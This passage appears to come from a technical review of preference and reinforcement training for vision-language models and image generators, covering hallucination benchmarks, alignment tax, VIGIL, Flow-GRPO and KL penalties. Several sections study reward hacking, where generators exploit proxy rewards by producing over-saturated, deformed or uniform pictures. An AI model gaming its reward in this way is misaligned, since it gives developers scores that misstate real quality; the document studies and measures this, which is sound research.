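The hallucination score rose from 1.8 to 2.1, even though hallucinations did not become less frequent. On the MMHal-Bench scale, an answer with a hallucination gets 0, 1 or 2 points depending on how informative it is, and an answer without one gets 3 to 6. A model can therefore gain points by being more informative while hallucinating just as often. The share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68% in the 7B model and from 55% to 57% in the 13B model. The benchmark has 96 questions, so these increases amount to one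 more answer with a hallucination in the 7B model and two more in the 13B model.

One of the paper's examples shows how close a helpful answer can be to an invented one. Asked where a photograph was taken, the fine-tuned model answered "the Houston airport", while LLaVA-RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The researchers present the second answer as more helpful, but the slogan in their reference answer, "Welcome to Houston, Texas", names only the city, and Houston has a second large airport.

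The scale also errs in the other direction, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because evasive answers can score well. A model that replied "I can't tell" to every question would get 3, more than either version of LLaVA-RLHF achieved (2.05 and 2.53). On POPE, the 7B model became slightly more cautious, answering "yes" to 41.8% of the questions, down from 47.1%, although "yes" is correct for half of them.

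### Whether larger models escape the tax

The 13B model showed no alignment tax on MMBench. Its score rose from 57.5 to 60.1, and it improved in all six ability categories. In the 7B model, logical reasoning fell by 4.1 points while perception across several objects rose by 4.1, which looks more like noise than a general decline. Sun and colleagues inferred that RLHF would not damage the general abilities of larger models.

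Results from two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend. The models also differed in image resolution (256×256 pixels for the smaller and 336×336 for the larger), and POPE scores fell by about a point for both.

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on newer models with twelve times as many comparisons. More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking answers to 30,000 questions about images, video and safety. Stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the answers. The researchers trained three models of up to 7 billion parameters with a version of DPO that weights a pair more heavily when a separate reward model scores its two answers far apart.

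On WildVision, which tests conversation, the largest of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, raised its win rate against other models from 15.2% to 37.2%. Its scores on most general tests rose a little, for example from 80.5 to 80.7 on a Chinese version of MMBench and from 59.1 to 61.6 on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures. Its scores fell on all three tests of real-world images, by 1.4 points on the English version of MME-RealWorld, 0.6 on the Chinese version and 0.7 on RealWorldQA. The 0.5B model's scores fell on the same three tests. Zhang and colleagues write only that they saw no significant improvement on these tests, and suggest that their data contained too few high-resolution images.

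The study reports no error bars either. The researchers tried five learning rates and five weights for an added SFT term and kept the best configuration, which would inflate the results if they chose it using the same benchmarks. The study used a 7B model, so it cannot test a prediction about models larger than 13B.

The hallucination result follows the earlier pattern almost exactly. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.54% (37 of 96). On another test, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell modestly, from 44.0% to 41.7%.

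MM-RLHF also supports the idea behind the captions. Its reward model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. On 170 test pairs, a version without critiques picked the better answer 75% of the time, and the full version did so 85% of the time. When the researchers supplied human critiques instead of the model's own, accuracy rose to 93%, so the model is weaker at finding an answer's faults than at scoring the answer once they are identified. ContextRL, a later method described by Wang and colleagues, takes the idea further by giving the reward model a complete reference solution.

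### Preference training that ignores the image

Captions help the reward model judge an answer's claims about the picture, but they do not control how the model being trained arrived at the answer. Suppose the preferred answer describes an apple in a photograph as red. The model can make this answer more likely by relying more on the photograph or by strengthening its association between apples and red. Either change lowers the DPO loss, but the second will produce a wrong answer when the apple is green.

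Several methods add a comparison that depends on the picture. Yu and colleagues describe Image DPO, which keeps the text the same and blurs or pixelates the image, and CHiP, which uses cropped or rotated images as the worse examples. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, left the image alone and blocked the connections through which the text part of the network reads it. Their method, VIGIL, uses the difference

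gain = log π(y | image, question) − log π(y | blocked image, question)

where y is the preferred answer. If the model gives the answer a probability of 60% with the image and 50% without it, the gain is 0.18, and the image has contributed very little. If the probability without the image is 6%, the gain is 2.3.

VIGIL adds a term to the DPO loss that treats the normal state as preferred to the blocked one. The term has the Bradley-Terry form and measures both states relative to the reference model under the same blocking. The model lowers this loss by assigning the answer a lower probability when it cannot use the image. A factor of 1 − tanh(|gain|) sets the strength of the term for each example. This factor is 0.82 and 0.02 in the two cases above, so the term nearly disappears when the image matters.

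Xiao and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on the same pool of preference data, so their results are a better test of the 2023 prediction. In the table, HA-DPO is an older method that trains the model to reject descriptions with deliberately added errors, and "Before" refers to the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Model | Method | MMBench, before and after | MathVista, before and after |
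|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 70.5, 71.2 | 48.2, 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DPO | 72.1, 72.5 | 51.2, 50.8 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | DPO | 79.2, 79.5 | 58.4, 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | DPO | 76.8, 77.2 | 54.5, 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | HA-DPO | 76.8, 76.5 | 54.5, 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VIGIL | 70.5, 72.5 | 48.2, 49.5 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | VIGIL | 79.2, 81.3 | 58.4, 60.1 |

Plain DPO raised MMBench scores and lowered MathVista scores at all four model sizes. The MathVista losses were between 0.2 and 0.5 points, and any one of them could be chance. On two text-only tests, the researchers found a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs with different random seeds. Chance is less likely to explain all four losses, although the runs were not independent because they shared training data. The losses also do not appear to shrink as models grow. At 72 billion parameters, HA-DPO lowered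 both MMBench and MathVista scores.

Large models show a small alignment tax on these tests, and it seems to depend more on the training method than on model size. The expectation that large models would have no alignment tax therefore looks too simple.

VIGIL's advantage comes from both its blocked-image term and its training on harder wrong answers. Without the blocked-image term, the 7B model's MathVista score falls from 49.5 to 49.0, and without the harder answers it falls to 48.8. The blocked-image term mattered more on the hallucination tests, where removing it lowered scores by 3.2 points on POPE and 3.4 on AMBER, which checks free-form descriptions. One comparison in the paper overstates VIGIL's total gain over DPO on POPE's random questions as 5.7 points, because it uses a DPO score of 82.8. The main results list DPO at 86.2 on the same test, which makes the gain 2.3 points.

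In Xiao and colleagues' measurements, plain DPO increased the model's use of the image, but much less than VIGIL did. On questions that depend heavily on the image, the average gain was 1.2 after SFT, 2.1 after DPO and 7.2 after VIGIL. These results fit a milder claim than their argument that DPO encourages models to neglect the image. The size of VIGIL's effect is a little puzzling, because its formula reduces the added term to 3% of its full strength at a gain of 2.1. DPO did slightly reduce the model's accuracy at drawing a box around a described object, from 45.2% to 44.8%, while VIGIL raised it to 49.5%.

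The paper reports scores on text-only tasks for the SFT model and VIGIL but not for plain DPO, so forgetting under plain DPO could have gone unnoticed. From the SFT model to VIGIL, general knowledge (MMLU) went from 74.8 to 74.6 and school mathematics (GSM8K) from 91.3 to 91.1, both within the variation between seeds.

Even on some tests with pictures, a model could become worse at reading images and still keep most of its score. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) applied a similar measure of gain to LLaVA-1.5. For one description of a cat, the gain was 0.92 with the right photograph, 0.41 with a cat of the wrong colour and −0.52 with a dog. Across whole benchmarks, the image mattered a good deal on POPE but much less on GQA and SQA, two common tests of visual question answering.

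## An image generator trained on one reward at a time

A vision-language model's description can be checked against the photograph, but an image generator's output has no original to check against, because many different pictures would fit a prompt like "a photo of a cow". Developers therefore rely on scores that each measure one aspect of a picture, such as its beauty or whether it contains the right objects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on several of these scores separately and recorded how the others changed.

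The generator, Janus-Pro, builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, rather than starting from random noise. It can also answer questions about images. Hong and colleagues ran their main experiments on the version with 1 billion parameters (1B) and repeated them on the 7B version. Each run went through the training prompts three times, which took about 3,000 steps.

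### What each reward measures

HPS (Human Preference Score) comes from a network fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. The network gives each picture a single score, so rich colours can make up for a misshapen hand.

Grounding DINO is an object detector. Used as a reward, it measures whether the objects named in the prompt are in the picture. It can recognise a tennis racket even when its frame is bent, and its score doesn't depend on whether the picture is attractive.

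The prompt-match model, called ORM in the paper, is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. A picture can fully fit the prompt "a teacher at a blackboard" even if the teacher has three arms.

A fourth run used HPS and the detector together. In every run, the researchers also tracked five metrics that were not used in training. Aesthetic Score and PickScore predict how much people will like a picture, DeQA rates image quality, VQAScore measures the match with the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both image quality and the match with the prompt.

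| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Detector, prompt match | Vivid, over-saturated colours |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| Prompt match | Prompt match | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on objects |
| HPS and detector | Moderate, steadier gains | No clear pattern | Still over-saturated |

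PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend in any of the runs. This may be stronger evidence that the pictures did not improve than the falls in other scores. A detector score could drop because unusual colours confuse the detector, but a real improvement in the pictures should have raised at least one of these three broader measures.

The curves for HPS stop at step 1,200, although the other runs continue to about 3,000. Hong and colleagues explain that the metric values "begin to collapse shortly after this point". They don't specify whether HPS itself collapsed, so the missing steps would have been the most informative. If HPS kept rising while the other metrics collapsed, the run was a clear case of overoptimisation, but if HPS collapsed too, the training had probably become unstable.

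### Deformities that earn full marks

All four runs produced pictures with structural faults, including distorted rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures to test whether the rewards penalise such faults. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, and human annotators had judged one deformed and the other free of deformities. A reward received one point for scoring the undeformed picture higher and half a point for a tie.

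| Reward | Sound picture higher | Tie | Deformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of trials. HPS is therefore no better than chance at this task. Aesthetic Score falls just below that range, so it may score deformed pictures higher, perhaps because they tend to be more colourful.

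The detector and the prompt-match model are about as accurate as HPS, but they mostly fail by giving both pictures in a pair the same score. They did this on more than 70% of the pairs and were right on about three-quarters of the rest. For a bird above a pair of scissors, the detector gave both pictures 1.0 and the prompt-match model gave both 0, while HPS gave the deformed picture the higher score, 0.299 against 0.280. GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so a tie does nothing to discourage the deformity, whereas a wrong ranking encourages it.

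### A reward made from a better question

ArtifactReward, the researchers' remedy, requires no new network. It puts a yes-or-no question about deformities to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, and turns the answer into a score:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 60% and "yes" 20%, the picture scores 0.75.

Almost all the work goes into the wording of the question. Hong and colleagues labelled about 200 generated pictures as sound or deformed and started with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" An automatic procedure then improved the question over several rounds:

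1. It collects pictures that the current question gets wrong.
2. A language model examines samples of these errors and suggests what is wrong with the question.
3. It rewrites the question in several ways.
4. The procedure scores every version by the log-probability that it gives to the correct labels, and keeps the best ones for the next round.

One resulting prompt lists irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors. It also includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles, which is useful because a surreal painting may distort anatomy on purpose.

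The paper does not state that the 202 test pairs were separate from the pictures used to tune the question. If they overlapped, the 80% accuracy partly measures fit to examples already used for tuning. A prompt of about fifty words is too short to encode 200 pictures, so the inflation may be modest. But even separate pairs from the same collection would share its typical faults, and none of the competing rewards were tuned on those faults. A stronger test is whether adding ArtifactReward to training improves pictures according to a different judge.

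### Better overall, worse in part

Hong and colleagues used WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For instance, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce a picture of mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, and the overall score weights these at 70%, 20% and 10%.

| Model and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
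|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| 1B, prompt match | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| 1B, HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B, before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
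| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

Every reward-trained 1B model beat the starting model on all three components, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward training degraded the models. HPS training raised consistency with the prompt, although it had lowered the detector and prompt-match scores during training.

Part of the explanation is that the small model started from a low level, so its pictures could become garish and still be better than before. The paper also doesn't specify which step of the HPS run the researchers tested. If it was one from before the collapse, the benchmark results leave out the worst of the damage.

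HPS training lowered the 7B model's overall score from 0.469 to 0.451, and both consistency and realism fell. A second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned judges, shows the same split between model sizes. HPS training raised the 1B model's total from 0.911 to 0.931 and lowered the 7B model's from 0.981 to 0.956. The 7B results are the paper's best evidence that raising the HPS score can make pictures worse by a measure not used in training, though neither table gives error margins.

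Even this verdict depends on how the three WISE components are weighted. With equal weights, the 7B model's average would rise slightly under HPS, from 0.511 to 0.515, because the gain in aesthetics would outweigh the two losses.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS brings a similar trade-off. In the 1B model, realism rose from 0.452 to 0.576 and aesthetics fell from 0.612 to 0.547. Consistency barely moved, so the higher overall score comes almost entirely from realism. A developer who valued aesthetics about twice as much as realism would gain little. In the 7B model, the overall score ended above its starting point, which hides a small remaining loss in consistency.

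Hong and colleagues regard the lower aesthetics as an expected result of less exaggerated colour. That is plausible, but GPT-4o made the aesthetic judgements, and the paper reports no human ratings of the benchmark pictures. People might agree that the colours had been too strong, or they might prefer the stronger colours.

EvalAlign, a benchmark with a score for how faithfully a picture reflects reality, gives clearer support to ArtifactReward. The 1B model scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the other rewards, so they hardly affected it. With ArtifactReward added, the scores ranged from 0.876 to 0.930. (The paper prints identical 7B figures on this test for the detector alone and for the detector with HPS, probably through a copying error.)

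### Adding rewards together

Training on HPS and the detector together gave higher WISE scores than training on either alone. The gain was small in the 1B model and large in the 7B model, where the pair scored 0.516, against 0.451 for HPS and 0.469 for the detector. T2I-R1, an existing recipe that adds the prompt-match model and a question-answering model, also reached 0.516. Models trained on HPS and the detector still produced over-saturated and deformed pictures. Combining two rewards can correct a fault that one of them penalises, but neither of these reliably penalises deformities such as a third arm.

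Rewards are also hard to combine when their scales differ. Suppose four pictures have HPS values of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, and detector scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0. If developers simply add the two, the ranking depends almost entirely on the detector scores, because they vary much more. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes Multi-GRPO, which standardises each reward within the group before adding them. In the example, the totals become −0.34, −1.45, 1.45 and 0.34, and the fourth picture moves ahead of the first. Standardising stops one reward from dominating the total because of its scale, but it also magnifies small differences in HPS, which are of little use for judging whether a picture is deformed.

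Some conflicts between rewards would remain with any scaling. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only on CLIP, a score for how well a picture matches its text. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen 7.3% and ICT, a related measure, had risen 6.2%, while two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen 2.8% and 4.4%. CLIP was also the least accurate of the four at predicting human choices, at 60%, compared with 73% for HPS and 88% for HP.

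Ba and colleagues blame part of the problem on treating all prompts alike. The best possible reward differs between prompts, so a plain request may already be near its limit while a complicated one has room to improve. Pushing both towards the same high target can force the first to gain reward through some shortcut. (In the loss that the paper criticises, the target is a constant and drops out of the gradient. The harm would have to come from continuing to push after a prompt has reached its limit.)

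The method generates many pictures for each prompt and finds those on the Pareto front, meaning those for which no other picture scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training moves the rewards of weaker pictures towards the front for their own prompt. The method also uses a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse. If these appear, it drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

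If training raises one reward by 10 points on half the pictures and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average goes up by 4 even though half the pictures are worse. The most widely applicable idea in Ba and colleagues' paper is to count the share of pictures that improve on every reward at once (the joint domination rate) and the share that get worse on every reward (the joint collapse rate).

By this stricter count, their method improved 48% of pictures on two rewards but only 17% on all four. If each reward had an independent, even chance of improving, about 6% of pictures would improve on all four, so 17% is well above chance but still a small minority. Human evaluators preferred the method's pictures nearly 80% of the time. People evidently can prefer a picture that doesn't improve on every reward, so the joint rate is better suited to finding hidden losses than to replacing human judgement.

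### Whether drawing lessons change how a model sees

Janus-Pro uses the same weights to interpret and generate images. Training that distorts the images it generates could therefore also damage its answers to questions about photographs, but Hong and colleagues tested only the generated images.

Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025) give the most direct warning in *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. In a pilot experiment on Janus-Pro-1B, they trained image generation on CLIP scores and question answering on correctness, in separate runs. They report that training on one task "may even impair performance on the other task", but they show the results only in a chart, without numerical values. Training on both tasks together worked better. Their final model's score rose from 0.73 to 0.77 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects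 in the right arrangement, and from 36.3 to 42.3 on MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects. Because that model was also trained to answer questions, its MMMU gain can't be used to judge the effect of image training alone.

Other experiments do give numbers. In the table, GenEval++ is a harder version of GenEval.

| Model | What earned reward | Image score, before and after | Understanding, before and after |
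|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen-1.5 | Pictures and edits | GenEval 0.85, 0.89 | Average of benchmarks 68.6, 68.6 |
| BAGEL | Pictures, with a written plan | GenEval++ 0.371, 0.593 | Questions about pictures 86.5, 86.7 |
| BAGEL | The same, plus criticism and correction | GenEval++ 0.371, 0.689 | Questions about pictures 86.5, 89.6 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Pictures and answers, unrelated examples | GenEval 0.88, 0.86 | MMMU 58.6, 56.1 |
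| Lumina-DiMOO | Pictures and answers, related examples | GenEval 0.88, 0.89 | MMMU 58.6, 61.3 |

Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a clean test in *UniGen-1.5*. They trained their 7B model for 1,500 steps on four combined rewards, including HPS and the prompt-match model that Hong and colleagues used, and its average understanding score did not change. But gains and losses could cancel out in the average, and 1,500 steps on four rewards is gentler than 3,000 steps on one. They also used a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

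Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding vs. Generation*, trained BAGEL to write a plan for a picture and then produce it, with a larger vision-language model scoring the result. Overall accuracy on questions about pictures was stable, but accuracy on counting questions fell from 79.3% to 76.1%. The full version of their method also rewards the model for criticising and correcting its own picture, which requires it to look closely. With this version, counting accuracy rose to 84.6%. The questions covered the same kinds of content as the training prompts, such as colours, numbers and positions, so they don't show whether the model got better or worse at reading a chart or a street sign. In another test, training on counting alone improved judgements about counting by 8.5 points and those about size and position by less than one point.

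The Lumina-DiMOO rows show that joint training can make both image generation and question answering worse. *PairUni* (Zheng, Teng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded pictures with HPS and answers for being correct. Both scores fell when pictures and questions were paired at random, but rose when the two concerned the same or similar images. In BAGEL, random pairs raised GenEval from 77.9 to 81.7 but lowered MMMU from 52.8 to 51.3, which is the trade-off people fear in a unified model. Zheng and colleagues found a possible cause in Janus-Pro-1B: the weight changes for the two tasks agreed more when the examples were related, with a median cosine similarity of 0.120, compared with 0.059 for random pairs. Both values are close to zero, so even related examples changed the weights in largely unrelated directions.

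Two less direct experiments also found little harm. *Endogenous Reprompting* (2026) reports a slight rise on the understanding test MME, from 1,155 to 1,179, but its reward trained a model to rewrite prompts rather than generate images. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) used rewards for describing and reconstructing images and found a 0.2% gain on a broad test.

No published experiment appears to have trained a unified model past its peak on a single image reward and reported scores for its understanding before and after. Studies of imitation training suggest that the result would depend on how much of the network the two abilities share. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, taught four models to draw particular people and objects from a few examples each. Understanding fell by 3.6 points in Chameleon, which uses nearly all of its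 network for both abilities, and barely fell in Janus-Pro, which has separate encoders for reading and producing images. The trained additions to the two networks were similar in size, so their size doesn't explain the difference.

Image training can still damage Janus-Pro's understanding, however. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) taught the 7B version to draw in an anime style, again by imitation. After one such run, its understanding scores were within noise of the original. When the model had first learned medical text, the same image training lowered its accuracy on POPE, the test of whether objects are present, from 86.8% to 81.9%. The training objective constrained only the image output, so the text output was free to drift. Penalising changes in the text output during image training removed the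 damage to untrained abilities without making the model worse at learning the new style.

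## Keeping an image generator close to its starting model

Janus-Pro assigns a probability to every token of a picture, so developers can compute a KL penalty as they would for a language model. Most image generators start from random noise and do not provide these probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, found a practical way to compute them and trained the same generator with and without the penalty, which shows what the penalty preserves.

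### Adding chance to every step

Their generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. Such a model learns from blends of a real picture and random noise:

x = (1 − t) · picture + t · noise

Here t runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). For any blend, the network predicts the velocity v, which is the noise minus the picture. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and repeatedly replaces x with x − h·v, where h is a small step, so x becomes slightly cleaner each time.

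This process has no randomness after the initial noise, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. GRPO, however, makes good outputs more probable, so it has to compare an output's probability before and after an update. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) explain in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that a flow model defines this probability only implicitly, through the whole chain of steps, so calculating it takes a lot of computation.

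Liu and colleagues treat each step as a separate decision and add fresh noise to it:

next x = x − h·v − (hσ²/2t) · n + σ√h · ε

In this formula, n = x + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise still in the picture, ε is the new noise, and σ sets its amount. The third term removes a little extra old noise to offset the new noise. With small enough steps, the pictures at each stage have the same distribution as before, although each one now follows a random path.

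Every step therefore draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known centre and spread, and its probability follows from the standard formula. So does the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model:

KL = ‖m − m₀‖² / (2σ²h)

If the two centres, m and m₀, are half a standard deviation apart, the divergence is 0.125, and if they are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.5. Both models add the same amount of noise, so the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocities they predict.

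The generator produces 24 pictures for each prompt, and GRPO applies each picture's group-relative score to all of its denoising steps. The researchers used ten steps per picture during training and 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast. Ten-step pictures have shifted colours and blurred details, but a rough comparison of their quality is enough for GRPO.

### Better composition and spelling

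The researchers trained the generator on three rewards in separate runs. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check composition. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 0.75. The second measures how accurately the generator writes requested text on a sign, so "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" also earns 0.75. The third is PickScore, the network that predicts human preferences.

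With the KL penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. The largest gain was in placing objects correctly relative to each other, where the score rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

After training on 60 kinds of object, the model improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 other kinds, so it had not merely memorised its training objects. Training on groups of two to four objects also raised its accuracy on groups of five or six from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate test of composition, six of seven scores rose, while the score for texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

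### What happened without the penalty

The table shows the final models. The five columns on the right are results on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts not used in training. ImageReward is another network trained on human preferences.

| Reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
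| Composition | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Composition | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, the composition run reached the same task score, but its scores on all five other measures fell, with image quality on DeQA dropping by almost a third. With the penalty, Aesthetic Score fell by 0.14 and DeQA by 0.06, and the other three scores rose. The pattern was the same but milder in the text runs.

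In the PickScore run without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this collapse. The measures in the table don't show the problem, since none of the five fell below its starting value in the PickScore runs and the model without the penalty has the highest Aesthetic Score. Liu and colleagues show the loss of diversity with sample pictures but don't give a number for it.

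They suggest that the metrics missed the problem because they overlap with PickScore. Models trained on people's choices between generated images can share biases. If the annotators for two datasets both favoured dramatic lighting, a generator that added it to every image would score higher on both metrics. One of the five columns is PickScore itself, so for that column only the prompts are new in those runs.

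Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because all five metrics also score one picture at a time. Ten copies of an excellent picture have the same average as ten different excellent pictures, even if the metric is always right. Finding the collapse requires comparing pictures with each other. (Scores for single pictures also miss many deformities, as Hong and colleagues found.)

Some loss of diversity follows from the objective itself. Suppose a generator uses two styles equally often, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. Without a penalty, the highest average reward comes from always using the first style, so a small difference in reward, possibly just an error in the reward model, is enough to eliminate the second. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, the optimal odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first style, and the second still appears in 27% of the pictures.

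### Whether the penalty only stops training early

Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. Gao and colleagues had found that, in text-only models, a KL penalty improved the gold reward no more than early stopping did.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same KL divergence, while Liu and colleagues compared runs with the same task score. In the text experiments, a penalised model had a higher proxy reward at any given KL divergence, so it reached a given proxy reward at a lower divergence. Past the peak in gold reward, a lower divergence means a higher gold reward.

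An unpenalised run that stopped equally close to the starting model would have the same gold reward but a lower proxy reward. This would not matter in the text experiments, where the proxy reward had no value of its own. But GenEval and the spelling reward measure part of what the user asked for, such as a sign with the right words on it, so a developer who stops early to protect image quality gives up some accuracy in following the prompt. The damage in these runs was to qualities that the reward left out, whereas Gao and colleagues used a single gold reward for the whole task.

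The penalised runs also took longer to reach the same task scores, so shorter training can't explain why their image quality fell less. But the final scores don't show how much quality the unpenalised model had already lost when its task score first reached 0.95, the point at which a careful developer would have stopped training. The result may also depend on the training settings, since Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the KL divergence small and nearly constant. A direct test would plot image quality against KL divergence for both kinds of run.

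Even that plot would use a different kind of distance from the one used for language models. A language model's output is its sequence of tokens, so the divergence between two models' token choices is the divergence between their outputs. An image generator can reach the same picture through many different sequences of steps, and the penalty compares those sequences. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that this sets an upper limit on how much the pictures have changed, but also penalises changes in the steps that make no difference to the pictures.

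They keep a penalty on the route for stability and add a second term that depends on the finished pictures. One version gives a picture a bonus for differing from the others for the same prompt. The second gives a bonus for bringing the group closer to what the starting model would have produced. On composition and text rendering, their models were up to 29% more diverse than models with only the ordinary penalty and the same reward. The second version reached 0.95 on GenEval, with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time than the penalised baseline.

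*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) limits which denoising steps the training can change, beginning with a few of the early steps and gradually adding more. On an older version of Stable Diffusion, the method matched prompts better than two rival methods at every level of diversity. As the reward rose, the rivals' pictures of "a dog washing dishes" became cartoonish and over-saturated.

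Before Flow-GRPO, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that developers relied on KL penalties and early stopping with little quantitative evidence for either. Their method, TDPO-R, trains a small network called a critic to predict the final reward from a half-finished image, which gives every denoising step its own reward. It also resets the critic's active neurons at regular intervals, because these may have fitted the earliest training examples too closely. Resetting the inactive neurons made overoptimisation worse. The researchers measured overoptimisation by training on one reward and testing on another. When they trained on Aesthetic Score, resetting active neurons preserved ImageReward scores better than a KL penalty did.

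### Letting the reference model move

A fixed reference model also holds back real improvement. *GARDO*, which shares four authors with Flow-GRPO, raises this objection (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Even the optimal model under the penalised objective favours pictures that the reference model already makes often. Suppose the starting model draws ten apples correctly 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct picture and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 0.5, the optimal model is right only 7% of the time. Lowering β to 0.2 raises this to 60%, but also gives less protection when the reward is wrong.

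A penalty is useful, He and colleagues argue, only for pictures whose reward is misleading. GARDO tries to identify those pictures and leave the rest alone:

1. **Select.** For each picture, the method calculates the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward, and subtracts its average share on two other metrics, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on spelling but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which is suspicious. With 80% and 90%, it would get 0.10. The KL penalty, with β at 0.04, applies to the most suspicious 10% at first. This share grows by a tenth when suspicion in a batch exceeds its recent maximum and shrinks by a tenth when it drops below the recent minimum.
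2. **Update the reference.** The current model becomes the new reference model whenever the KL term passes 0.0001, or after 100 training steps if it has not.
3. **Reward diversity.** DINOv3, a network that represents the content of images, measures how far each picture is from its nearest neighbour in the group. If the picture's group-relative score is positive, the method multiplies it by that distance. Two pictures with a score of 1.0 and distances of 0.3 and 0.1 end up with 0.3 and 0.1.

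The third rule leaves negative scores unchanged, so a bad picture gains nothing from being strange. He et al. describe the rule as amplifying diverse pictures. But in the printed formula, any distance below 1 shrinks a positive score, so training would then depend more on suppressing bad pictures than on promoting good ones.

The researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of training steps, 600 for text and 2,000 for composition. The last three columns again come from DrawBench. Diversity is the average DINOv3 distance between pictures for the same prompt, and HPSv3 is a later version of the human preference score HPS. The runs with a fixed penalty used a β of 0.01 and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

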